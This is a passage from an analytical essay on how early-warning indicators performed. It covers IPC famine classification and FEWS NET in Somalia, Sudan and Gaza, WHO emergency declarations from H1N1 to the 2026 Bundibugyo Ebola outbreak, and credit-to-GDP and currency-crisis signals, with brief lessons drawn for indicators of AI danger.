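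Many people died in the drought of 2017 to 2019, even though no famine was declared. *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* (Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) estimates 79,600 excess deaths, about three-tenths of the toll in the earlier famine. The studies cover different areas and use different baselines, so the comparison is rough.

The next drought also shows how hard it is to judge a warning afterwards. In September 2022, the IPC projected famine in two Somali districts by the end of the year, but aid increased and neither district was classified as being in famine. Ouchtar and colleagues estimate 71,100 excess deaths between January 2022 and June 2024 (95% interval 28,200 to 125,100), about nine in ten of them among children under five. Calling the warning a false alarm because of the classification would overlook these deaths.

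### Does the IPC exaggerate hunger?

*Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* tested many donors' suspicion that aid agencies inflate the figures to attract money, and found undercounting instead. It averaged the underlying survey measures from 1,849 local assessments to estimate how many people were in phase 3 or worse. The averages implied 293.1 million, while the working groups had counted 226.9 million. On that comparison, the IPC missed more than one in five people in urgent need.

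The researchers also looked for signs that analysts were avoiding a threshold. An area enters phase 3 when at least 20% of its people are in that phase or worse. In almost 10,000 assessments, 46% more areas than expected had a figure of about 15%, just below the threshold, and fewer than expected were just above it. This suggests that when in doubt, analysts tend to choose the figure that does not call for urgent action. But most of the undercount occurred away from the threshold.

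The average of several imperfect surveys is only an estimate of the true number of hungry people. Local analysts may know that one measure is misleading in their country or expect aid that will reduce hunger. But dropping any single measure did not change the result, and the working groups undercounted more when the measures disagreed. Baylis, one of the researchers, told UC Santa Barbara that the groups seem to worry about being accused of overestimating and so undercount when in doubt. If this is right, donors' suspicion has made the indicator less sensitive.

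The famine threshold may also be too high for some places. *Outdated mortality benchmarks risk missing early signs of famine* (2026) describes a Lancet paper in which L.H. Lumey and colleagues argue that the IPC's mortality condition was designed for rural Africa. In a middle-income city, where normal death rates are lower, mass starvation can last a long time before deaths reach two per 10,000 people each day.

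### Disputes in Sudan and Gaza

A famine finding triggers no automatic penalty, but it can embarrass a government and support a legal case. The NYC Food Policy Center's *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza* points out that courts can treat the starvation of civilians as a war crime, which gives the committee's conclusions legal and political weight. Governments therefore have reason to dispute them.

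In August 2024, the Famine Review Committee found famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Sudan's Darfur region. Sudan's army-led government, which was at war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, rejected the finding. In December, it suspended its participation in the IPC, accusing it of issuing unreliable reports that undermined Sudan's sovereignty and dignity. The government objected that the forthcoming analysis lacked recent malnutrition data and an assessment of the latest harvest, and it doubted that anyone could collect sound data in areas its enemy held.

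The committee published its findings the next day and identified famine in five areas. It relied on the available malnutrition and mortality evidence, and the IPC's analysis held that fighting kept many people from benefiting from the harvest. Missing data was a weakness, but the war caused many of the gaps, and waiting for complete surveys would have let either side delay a finding by blocking access.

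The Zamzam finding had some influence. Two weeks later, the government reopened an important border crossing for aid from Chad, although diplomats had already been pressing it to do so. The siege around Zamzam continued, and the Rapid Support Forces overran the camp in April 2025. In November, the committee found famine in the besieged cities of El Fasher and Kadugli.

The arguments over Gaza were about method as well as access. In March 2024, the IPC projected that famine was imminent in the north. FEWS NET later judged that famine had probably begun, but in June the IPC's Famine Review Committee found too little evidence to agree, partly because more food had entered the area. Critics treated the March projection as a false alarm. Defenders replied that the projection could have been correct at the time, since food deliveries had increased after the warning.

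In December 2024, FEWS NET reported that famine was unfolding in northern Gaza. Jack Lew, the US ambassador to Israel, called the report irresponsible and said it used an outdated population figure. FEWS NET withdrew the report after its funder, USAID, asked it to. Lew's objection was substantive, because a much smaller population would mean a different number of deaths. But because the funder had intervened directly over a particular finding, outsiders had reason to doubt FEWS NET's independence whether or not Lew was right.

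On 22 August 2025, the committee found famine, with reasonable evidence, in the governorate that includes Gaza City. Israel's foreign ministry accused the IPC of halving its malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15% and ignoring its own condition on deaths. The IPC answered that the two percentages apply to different measurements. The threshold is 30% when surveyors compare children's weight with their height and 15% when they measure only upper-arm circumference. The IPC had adopted the 15% threshold years earlier and used it in other countries.

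The committee acknowledged that it had no complete count of deaths. It argued that the systems for recording them had broken down, and inferred from the malnutrition figures and other evidence that mortality had probably passed the threshold. The objection about malnutrition is weak given the IPC's written rules. The objection about deaths is stronger because the committee had to rely on judgement, but a government that controls access to an area can prevent the survey that would settle the matter.

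A ceasefire began in October 2025, and more food entered Gaza. In December, the IPC reported that no part of the territory was still in famine. Israel presented this as an admission that famine had never existed, while the IPC attributed the improvement to the ceasefire and better access. PreventionWeb's *2026 Global report on food crises* (2026) records famine in parts of Gaza and Sudan during 2025, with risks continuing into 2026.

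### When the main funder stopped paying

The Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025, and FEWS NET went offline for the first time in its history. Devex's *USAID-funded famine early warning system goes offline due to aid freeze* quotes an aid official who said there was no alternative. NPR (2025) reported that governments and aid groups that relied on the network felt they were working without the information they needed. The contractors dismissed their staff, but many kept working informally, Tanya Boudreau of FEWS NET told KVPR (2025).

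The IPC continued to operate because its working groups had other sources of data. But FEWS NET had supplied much of the information the Famine Review Committee examined, and its forecasts had provided a second assessment that did not depend on the host government's consent. Michelle Jurkovich, a food aid researcher, told NPR in 2026 that such systems lose credibility if governments can influence them, including by deciding where analysts may collect data.

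Other cuts and restrictions also reduced the supply of data. The global count of people in acute hunger fell from 295 million in 2024 to 266 million in 2025. According to UNHCR's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen*, the drop was largely due to missing data, not a real improvement in conditions. Farming Portal's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* reports that 18 of the 65 countries and territories selected for the count had no usable figures because of data restrictions, limited funding and the low priority given to data collection. FEWS NET's closure was only one cause of these gaps, and nobody has measured its separate effect.

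The website returned at the end of June 2025, and staff planned to cover all the same countries as before by October, according to NPR. Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID’s flagship famine warning system, is back online* reported that management was moving to the State Department. But FEWS NET has not reported on Gaza since autumn 2025, and in August 2026 its regular outlook on food aid needs left out Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, three countries to which the United States had cut aid.

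Somalia was omitted when about 6.5 million Somalis faced acute food insecurity. The World Food Programme was feeding 350,000 people a month there, down from about two million when it had more American money. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former USAID official who now runs Refugees International, accused the administration of not wanting its own system to document the damage its cuts had done. The State Department told NPR that coverage had always changed with need, policy priorities, access and cost. After protests, the department promised on 31 August to resume reports on the three countries in September.

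Nobody has proved Konyndyk's charge, but the government that paid for the indicator had a clear conflict of interest. It was also a major donor, so an accurate report could show that its own decisions were making hunger worse. It could prevent such reports by no longer paying for them, without falsifying anything. Having several funders with different interests would make it harder for one of them to stop the reports. An indicator of AI danger that depended on one government or company would have the same weakness, and several funders would help there too.

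### Money released by a forecast

In 2012, Bailey proposed that donors agree in advance on the triggers that would release their money. Officials would then not have to defend a new decision each time a forecast looked bad. Aid agencies now call this anticipatory action. It requires a forecast, a threshold, money that is already available and a plan for spending it.

The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund tried this in Bangladesh in 2020, with $5.2 million for floods on the Jamuna River. The trigger had two stages. Agencies began to prepare when a forecasting model gave more than a 50% chance that the river's flow would reach a level expected about once in five years and stay there for three days. They acted when Bangladesh's flood centre forecast that the water would rise 0.85 metres above the official danger level within five days. The forecasts met both conditions in July.

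As part of the response, the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to 23,434 households. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill, Dercon and Brunckhorst, 2021) compared recipients with similar households that had not received the money. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were eating better than the other households, had lost fewer assets and had borrowed on less costly terms. The researchers did not assign the payments at random, so other differences between the households may explain part of the effect.

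Of the responses to famine and hunger warnings described here, the Jamuna payments came closest to action without a new political decision, because donors had already paid into the fund and officials had already approved the plan. The sum was also small, less than 1% of what donors had given for Somalia by August 2011. Nobody on the Jamuna gained by hiding the height of the river, and the payments did not require a warring army to open a road. A company that had promised to pause AI development at a threshold would have much more to lose when the threshold was crossed, and would have to carry out the promise itself.

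Triggers for hunger are harder to design than triggers for floods. In 2020, the same UN fund released $15 million for Somalia under a plan that used projections of food insecurity on the IPC scale. If analysts tend to choose figures just below a threshold, this kind of trigger will sometimes fail to release money when people need it.

Malawi experienced a similar failure with drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union. The government paid a premium of nearly $5 million for the 2015–16 growing season. Drought destroyed crops and left more than six million people short of food, but the insurer's model calculated that too few people were affected to justify a payment. The model was based on a slower-maturing type of maize than the one most farmers had planted. After the government complained, the insurer corrected the model and agreed to pay about $8 million.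 The money arrived in January 2017, nine months after Malawi had declared a national disaster.

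## Pandemic alarms

Pandemic alarms have stronger backing in international law than famine monitors have ever had. Under the International Health Regulations, 197 states must report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations. But the rules on response are much weaker, and no state has to follow WHO's advice after an alarm.

### From a national report to an international alarm

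The older regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In 2002 and 2003, SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, spread from southern China while officials there concealed its extent. WHO had no legal basis for demanding information. Its members rewrote the regulations in 2005 to cover any event that could spread disease across borders, and the revision took effect in June 2007.

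When a government learns of an unusual outbreak, its officials ask four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If the answer to at least two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. A government may therefore have to report an outbreak partly because other countries are likely to penalise it for having one.

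WHO can also follow up news reports and rumours. It must first ask the government concerned to verify them, and the government must reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses help, WHO can share what it knows with other states. Otherwise, it generally doesn't share a notification with other states until certain conditions are met, such as confirmed international spread.

WHO's Director-General then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other states and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected government and a committee of outside experts, but neither can veto the decision. A declaration turns information held by a few officials into common knowledge.

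A WHO emergency declaration compels governments to do very little. WHO issues "temporary recommendations", which the International Health Regulations define as non-binding advice. States may impose stricter measures than WHO recommends if they explain them. WHO cannot fine a government for hiding an outbreak or send inspectors without that government's consent.

For years the alarm was also a yes-or-no decision. The 2005 text created a single legal status and attached the temporary recommendations to it, so WHO had no formal way to say that an outbreak was worrying but not yet an emergency. In borderline cases, committees had to weigh the danger against the damage a declaration might do, which made the alarm a less reliable measure of the danger. During the Ebola outbreak that began in eastern Congo in 2018, the committee declined three times to recommend a declaration. In June 2019, its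 acting chair said there was nothing to gain from one and potentially a lot to lose, since other countries might close their borders. WHO declared the emergency a month later.

### Too loud in 2009, too late in 2014

WHO first used its new power on 25 April 2009, after laboratories had identified a new H1N1 influenza virus, known as swine flu, in Mexico and the United States. It had a separate six-phase scale for influenza, and on 11 June it moved to phase 6, which meant a pandemic. By then countries had confirmed nearly 30,000 cases.

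Phase 6 required sustained outbreaks in at least two regions of the world, regardless of how many people the virus killed. Several European governments had signed contracts that committed them to buying vaccine once WHO declared a pandemic. This pre-agreed response worked as planned, but the trigger was a poor guide to how much vaccine people would need. Most patients had a mild illness, and governments were left with millions of unused doses.

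In 2010, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO and national authorities of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear. The *British Medical Journal* reported that some experts who had helped write WHO's pandemic guidance had been paid by vaccine and drug makers. In 2011, an independent review led by Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it criticised WHO for keeping the committee members' names secret and for lacking a consistent measure of severity.

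Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths from the 2009 H1N1 flu. In 2012, Dawood and colleagues estimated that the true figure for the first year was about 284,500, with a range from 151,700 to 575,400. They also estimated that four-fifths of the dead were under 65. The warning was therefore not a false alarm, although the response was larger than turned out to be necessary.

Five years later, WHO faced the opposite accusation, that it had raised the alarm too late. It published Guinea's confirmation of Ebola on 23 March 2014. Within days, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called the outbreak unprecedented, and in June it said the outbreak was out of control. WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, four and a half months after the confirmation, when countries had reported more than 1,700 cases and 900 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,300 people.

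Internal WHO documents from June 2014, published by the Associated Press in 2015, show that officials worried a declaration would anger the affected countries and damage their economies. One memo warned that governments might see it as a hostile act. The criticism after 2009 may also have made officials cautious, but the documents are mostly about diplomacy and trade.

Those fears had some basis. An independent panel chaired by Barbara Stocking found in 2015 that nearly a quarter of WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures that went beyond WHO's advice. The panel still concluded that WHO should have acted sooner, and it proposed an intermediate level of alert.

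### The month after the COVID-19 declaration

The emergency committee on COVID-19 first met on 22 and 23 January 2020, when countries had confirmed about 600 cases, nearly all in China. Its members split almost evenly, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus did not declare an emergency. The committee complained about having to choose between yes and no and asked for an intermediate level. When it met again on 30 January, it agreed that the outbreak was an emergency, and Tedros declared one that day. China then had 7,711 confirmed cases, and 18 other countries had 83 between them.

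The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's members had requested, concluded in 2021 that Tedros could have declared the emergency by 22 January, about a week earlier than he did. But it also called February 2020, after the declaration, a lost month, because most governments waited to see what would happen instead of preparing tests, protective equipment and hospitals.

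Some governments had acted before the declaration. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. South Korean officials met test manufacturers on 27 January and asked them to develop a test quickly. Taiwan had suffered from SARS, and South Korea had an outbreak of MERS, a related disease, in 2015. Recent experience seems to have made the same information more persuasive, as it did in Somalia in 2017.

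Many other governments imposed strict measures only around 11 March, when Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic. The word had no legal force under the regulations, unlike the January declaration, but it may have prompted governments to act because everyone understood it. Visible harm may have mattered more, since hospitals in northern Italy were already overwhelmed and Italy had announced a national lockdown two days earlier.

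The inaction in February is hard to explain as a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that bought tests and masks would have been better off whatever its neighbours did. Most governments still waited, despite a public warning and a selfish reason to act on it. A declaration alone is likely to achieve even less with AI companies if responding to it would mean giving up revenue or a lead over their rivals.

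### A second level of alarm

An amended version of the regulations took effect on 19 September 2025. It adds a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that meets four conditions:

- it has spread widely within and between several states, or is at high risk of doing so
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
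- it requires rapid, fair and closely coordinated international action that involves the whole of government and society

Because a high risk is enough for the first three conditions, WHO does not have to wait until hospitals are full to declare the new level. But the new level is above the old one, and the committee of January 2020 and the Stocking panel had wanted one below it. During the negotiations, states rejected an "early action alert" for events that fell short of an emergency. A committee unsure whether an outbreak is an emergency at all therefore still faces the same choice.

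The amendments also give WHO a larger role in getting vaccines and medicines to countries that need them, and they create a committee of states to oversee implementation. The committee can advise and assist governments but cannot penalise them.

According to WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization*, the amendments were in force for 184 of the 197 states after Palestine joined in December 2025. Nine states had rejected them. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have done so for political reasons, mainly concern about sovereignty. Others, including Austria and Brazil, had said they needed their parliaments' approval first. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had objected to an earlier procedural change, so the amendments were delayed for them until at least September 2026.

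The American objection matters most because the United States is a large funder of outbreak response and has left WHO. Kennedy and Rubio (2025), in *United States Rejection of 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, presented the decision as keeping a promise to fight for Americans in the international system. The United States remains bound by the older text, which has no "pandemic emergency" category, so it is unclear what declaring one would mean for the country.

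The first Ebola emergency under the amended rules came in May 2026. On 15 May, a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed an outbreak in Ituri, an eastern province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment. Tedros declared an international emergency on 17 May, before any committee had met. WHO (2026) noted that no Director-General had done this before. Tedros decided it was not a pandemic emergency, and the committee agreed two days later.

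WHO thus declared an emergency two days after laboratory confirmation, compared with four and a half months in 2014. The warning still came late, because the virus had been circulating for some time before anyone identified it. WHO's statement announcing the emergency, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), reports eight confirmed cases in Ituri, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths.

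A fast declaration also did not contain the epidemic. By 17 November, WHO (2026) had received reports of more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths across eight Congolese provinces. Uganda, which had the same warning and the same virus, stopped its outbreak after 20 confirmed cases and two deaths. Its task was easier because almost all of its early patients had crossed from Congo and its health workers did not have to operate in a war zone. In Ituri, a correct warning could not give responders safe access, as in Somalia in 2011, because fighting had newly displaced more than 100,000 people and miners moved constantly through the area.

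### Omicron and the cost of reporting first

Uganda faced travel bans despite its openness, as South Africa had earlier. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa and Botswana found a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. That evening, Britain said it would suspend flights from six countries in southern Africa. WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November, and the United States and the European Union soon restricted travel from the region too.

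South Africa's government protested that the travel bans punished it for being good at detecting variants. Dutch scientists then found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. By mid-December, WHO had recorded it in 89 countries. The loss of flights also threatened South African laboratories' supplies of chemicals for tracking the virus.

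Each government that imposed a ban had a plausible reason. Nobody yet knew how severe Omicron was, and a few days' delay could be useful. The bans did little harm to the countries that imposed them and a lot to South Africa. But if many governments reason this way, the next country to find something dangerous has a reason to keep quiet, and everyone loses the early warning.

A simple calculation, with invented figures, shows what would change that motive. Suppose a government has found an outbreak. Let *T* be what it would lose from travel and trade bans, *H* the help it would receive for reporting, *d* the chance that others will discover an outbreak it hides, and *R* the additional penalty for having hidden it. Reporting leaves the government with *H* − *T*. Hiding costs it *d*(*T* + *R*) on average. Reporting is better when

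*H* + *dR* > (1 − *d*)*T*.

If bans would cost $100 million, the penalty for hiding is $20 million and the chance of discovery is 50%, the government needs more than $40 million in help before reporting pays. At a 90% chance of discovery, reporting pays without any help. The calculation leaves out another reason to report, which is that prompt foreign assistance can save lives.

Countries could therefore offset the penalty by restricting travel less, paying early reporters, detecting hidden outbreaks more reliably or punishing concealment. So far, it has been difficult to get governments to hold back on travel restrictions. In May 2026, WHO advised that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade because of Ebola. The next day, the United States announced an entry ban on most foreign visitors from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, according to Scientific American (2026).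 Canada and the United Arab Emirates also imposed bans. In The Standard's *Uganda slams unfair Ebola air travel restrictions*, a senior Ugandan health official objected that blanket restrictions "undermine confidence in countries that report outbreaks openly". Tedros argued similarly when he urged governments to reconsider, according to News On AIR's *WHO chief calls for reconsideration of travel bans* (2026).

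Uganda did not follow WHO's advice either. It closed its border with Congo, DW reported. In October, after infected travellers had passed through Uganda on their way to Kenya and Nigeria, it barred people who had been in Congo from transiting (Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026)). Governments that suffer from bans still impose them when the danger is in a neighbouring country, so they would probably break a general promise of restraint.

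Payments tied to outbreak thresholds can also come late or not at all. In 2017, the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which sold bonds to investors and would use their money when an outbreak passed certain thresholds. For Ebola, one condition was that at least 20 people had died in a second country. The outbreak of 2018 to 2020 killed more than 2,000 people in Congo but very few elsewhere, so the bonds paid nothing. They paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but not until April 2020, months after the emergency began. A scheme meant to reward early reporting would have to pay when a government confirms an outbreak, before many people have died.

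States are negotiating another kind of reward. Under a planned annex to the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty WHO members adopted in 2025, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic data, and in return get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target for finishing it. Until then, a country that shares a sample has no guarantee of receiving the vaccine made from it.

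Uganda reported its first two cases promptly despite what had happened to South Africa, so the prospect of bans does not stop every government from reporting. No one knows how many governments have concealed cases to avoid bans, because successful concealment leaves no record. AI companies would face the same temptation under a shared indicator. If customers left the more watchful company in the breakout-rate example, that company would have a reason to look less carefully.

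### Detection without permission

Of the four remedies, better detection depends least on the goodwill of governments. ProMED, an email and web service founded in 1994, publishes reports from doctors, local newspapers and its readers after specialist moderators check them. On 10 February 2003, it published an American doctor's question about rumoured deaths in the Chinese city of Guangzhou. China reported the outbreak, later named SARS, to WHO the next day. On 30 December 2019, ProMED posted a request for information about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, which alerted many specialists outside China to COVID-19.

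It also published the first report of MERS, in September 2012, from Ali Mohamed Zaki, a virologist at a hospital in Saudi Arabia. Zaki said that the authorities were furious and that he lost his job, so individuals who report early can suffer for it as well.

The Canadian government and WHO created the other main service, the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), in the late 1990s. Its software searched news in several languages, and its analysts sent alerts to subscribers around the world. In November 2002, GPHIN picked up Chinese reports of an unusual respiratory illness in Guangdong, three months before China notified WHO.

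Neither service had secure support. ProMED belongs to a scientific society with little money, which announced in 2023 that it would start charging for subscriptions. More than twenty moderators suspended their work in protest over late pay and having no say in the plan. Management decisions damaged GPHIN. In 2018, Canada's public health agency began requiring senior officials to approve alerts, and the network issued none between May 2019 and August 2020, as the *Globe and Mail* revealed. Its analysts noticed the Wuhan cluster on the night of 30 December 2019 and included it in a report for Canadian officials, but international subscribers received no alert.

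The world probably lost little time when Canada's GPHIN issued no alert, because ProMED had published the news the same night. If GPHIN had been the only network, a change in an approval procedure could have prevented any warning. WHO (2026) wants every country to be able, by 2030, to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours of its appearance.

### Preparedness scores

Some indicators try to measure, before any outbreak starts, how well a country would cope with one. The best known is the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group, first published in October 2019 with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. Researchers used public documents to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries. The questions covered prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance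 with international norms and the wider political and economic risks. The average score was 40.2 out of 100.

The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. President Trump cited the ranking at a press conference on 26 February 2020 as evidence that the country was ready. Both countries later had some of the highest early death tolls among rich countries.

Abbey and colleagues compared the scores with how wealthy countries performed in 2020 and found that the index had overrated several near the top. In 2022, a larger study in *The Lancet* by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators examined 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections.

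Defenders of the index reply that raw death counts make well-prepared countries look worse than they were. These countries tend to be rich, so they have older populations and record more of their deaths. Suppose a virus infects the same share of people everywhere and kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else. A country where 20% of people are over 65 will lose about 1.1% of those infected, while one where 3% are over 65 will lose about 0.25%. If the younger country also records a third of its deaths, the older one's recorded death rate will be about thirteen times as high, even though both controlled the virus equally well.

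Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for both problems in a 2023 study of 183 countries. They measured excess mortality, the number of deaths above what was normal before the pandemic, and compared it with the level expected from each country's age structure. Countries with higher scores had lower mortality, but only after these adjustments.

The adjustments are reasonable, and comparisons that omit them are weak evidence against the index. But several of the researchers had helped to create the index. Many poor countries also lack complete death records, so their excess mortality is estimated with statistical models. Some of these models use income and the quality of health care, which both overlap with what the index measures. This overlap could produce part of the relationship.

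Even if countries with higher scores did fare better on average, the index's ranking of the top countries would still be a poor guide to how they fared. Japan has a much older population than the United States and Australia a broadly similar one, yet both lost far fewer people per head in the first two years of the pandemic. The index mostly recorded a country's plans, laboratories and legal powers. American leaders had more of these than anyone in February 2020 but made little use of them. The next edition of the index, in 2021, again ranked the United States first. Published safety policies at AI companies raise the same doubt, because a company may have a policy and not use it.

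## Financial crisis indicators

Unlike WHO, banking regulators can order the companies they supervise to prepare for a danger. They also have records of many past crises. These advantages did not produce a clear warning before the 2008 crisis.

### Choosing a threshold

In a currency crisis, a currency suddenly loses much of its value, or a central bank spends much of its reserves defending it. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed a warning system now known as the signals method. When an indicator passes its own threshold, economists treat this as a warning that a crisis may follow within 24 months. Exports and the gap between the inflation-adjusted exchange rate and its trend had among the best records.

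An economist chooses a threshold by testing several values on past data. Suppose an indicator has 1,000 monthly readings, 200 of them from the two years before a crisis. The table gives invented results for three thresholds.

| | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits (warning, and a crisis within 24 months) | 140 | 80 | 20 |
| Misses (no warning, but a crisis within 24 months) | 60 | 120 | 180 |
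| False alarms (warning, but no crisis) | 280 | 80 | 10 |
| Quiet months (no warning and no crisis) | 520 | 720 | 790 |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Chance of a crisis after a warning | 33% | 50% | 67% |

The noise-to-signal ratio is the share of calm months with a false alarm, divided by the share of pre-crisis months with a correct warning. With *A* hits, *B* false alarms, *C* misses and *D* quiet months, it is

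[*B* / (*B* + *D*)] / [*A* / (*A* + *C*)].

For the middle threshold, this is 10% divided by 40%, or 0.25. Lower is better, and an indicator that gave warnings at random would score about 1.

The signals method selects the high threshold here because it has the lowest ratio, but that threshold gives no warning in 90% of the months before a crisis. It is the best choice only if misses do little more harm than false alarms. If a missed month does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, the low threshold does the least total harm, despite its 280 false alarms. Someone worried about an AI catastrophe would probably weigh misses at least that heavily.

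Warnings are also less reliable when disasters are rare, because false alarms can outnumber correct warnings. Suppose the middle threshold still catches 40% of pre-crisis months and gives false alarms in 10% of calm ones, but only 20 months in 1,000 precede a crisis. It would then produce 8 correct warnings and 98 false alarms, so only 7.5% of warnings would precede a crisis. Nobody can do this calculation for the worst losses of control over AI, because none has happened.

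The method did moderately well on crises that came after the data used to develop it. In *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, Edison found that it anticipated some of the 1997 and 1998 crises fairly well. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, Edison also found that it gave many false alarms and could not predict exact timing. The same review describes a test by Berg and Pattillo in which the method did better than random guessing, and a standard statistical model did only slightly better than the method.

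### Credit growth and bank capital

Banking crises often follow years in which households and companies borrow much faster than the economy grows. In 2010, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors that agrees on international standards, linked a measure of this borrowing to the amount of capital banks must hold. Capital is the money from a bank's owners that absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. The link is part of Basel III, the rules the committee wrote after the 2008 crisis.

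The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) explains how to calculate the credit-to-GDP gap. An authority divides all credit to households and non-financial companies by annual GDP, expresses the result as a percentage and subtracts its long-term trend. The committee calculates the trend with a Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard statistical tool that draws a smooth line through the data. It uses a one-sided version, which relies only on data available at the time.

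The gap then gives a guide to the countercyclical capital buffer, the extra capital that banks build up during a credit boom and can use in a crisis. The guide is zero when the gap is 2 percentage points or less, and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets when it is 10 or more. (Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, with the riskier ones counted more heavily.) Between those points it rises in a straight line:

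guide buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8.

A gap of 6 points therefore gives 1.25%. A bank with €200 billion of risk-weighted assets would need €2.5 billion of additional capital.

In Britain, the gap first passed 2 points in the third quarter of 2004, three years before the crisis began there, and it reached 10 two years later. The gap averaged more than 2 in the year before 19 of the 24 banking crises in the committee's data. It was already above 2 in the third year before 18 of them, which matters because banks may get up to a year's notice of an increase. The gap was above 2 in both periods for all nine crises that the committee classes as very severe.

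This record looks better than a real forecast would, because the committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 by studying these same crises. Even so, the gap missed some of them. Before 2008, it averaged about 1 in Switzerland, −6 in Japan and −11 in Germany. The committee classes these as crises that came from banks' international exposures, which a measure of domestic borrowing is likely to miss. An indicator that measured each AI company separately would have a similar weakness if the harm came from a model the company had bought or copied from someone else.

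The gap is harder to game than a narrower measure because it counts credit from any lender, so a country cannot lower it by shifting loans from banks to investment funds.

Most criticism concerns the trend, which is purely statistical and, as the committee concedes, handles turning points badly. A long boom also pulls the trend up, so dangerous borrowing starts to look normal. Britain's trend was 122.6% of GDP in late 2004 and 149.7% in mid-2009. Debt of 150% would have given a gap of 27 points in 2004 and almost none in 2009.

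The gap can also rise because GDP falls. In early 2009, Britain's GDP was shrinking and the gap reached 23.8, so following the guide would have meant setting the largest buffer just when banks needed to use their capital. The Basel Committee therefore tells authorities to compare the guide with other evidence rather than follow it mechanically, to explain their decisions, and to release the buffer promptly in a crisis.

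Economists still disagree about how useful the credit-to-GDP gap is. Wezel (2019), in *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, studied European Union countries and argued that the gap is not always the best guide to the loan losses a buffer has to cover. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, accept many of the criticisms but call the gap a robust single indicator of growing financial weakness. They were not assessing it as outsiders, since they worked at the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee.

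Britain has largely stopped using the gap to set its buffer. Before the pandemic, the Bank of England set the buffer at 1% although the gap was well below zero, and in March 2020 it cut the buffer to zero at once so that banks could keep lending. The buffer is now 2%, which the Bank treats as its normal level. An indicator with a published formula, agreed thresholds and legal backing has become one piece of evidence among many. Officials were able to correct the indicator's errors because they had discretion, which also allows an authority to ignore a correct warning.

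### Could anyone have predicted 2008?

Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, tested whether information available before the crisis could explain which countries suffered most. They measured the damage to each of 107 countries by the changes in its GDP, share prices, exchange rate and credit rating during 2008. They tested more than sixty possible causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier, including house prices, bank regulation, foreign reserves and trade imbalances.

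Most of the causes economists commonly cite had no clear link to the damage. Rose and Spiegel concluded that early warning systems deserve scepticism because they must also predict when a crisis will come, which is harder than explaining afterwards where it struck. In an update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis* (2011), they tried other measures of damage and other groups of countries. Richer countries seemed to suffer more and countries with current account surpluses seemed better protected, but few indicators were reliable.

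Studies covering longer periods are more encouraging. *Credit Booms Gone Bust* (Schularick and Taylor, 2012) used data on 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2008 and found that rapid credit growth helped predict financial crises. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood and colleagues, 2022) found that when both credit and asset prices had grown fast for three years, a country's chance of a crisis in the next three years was about 40%, compared with about 7% in normal times.

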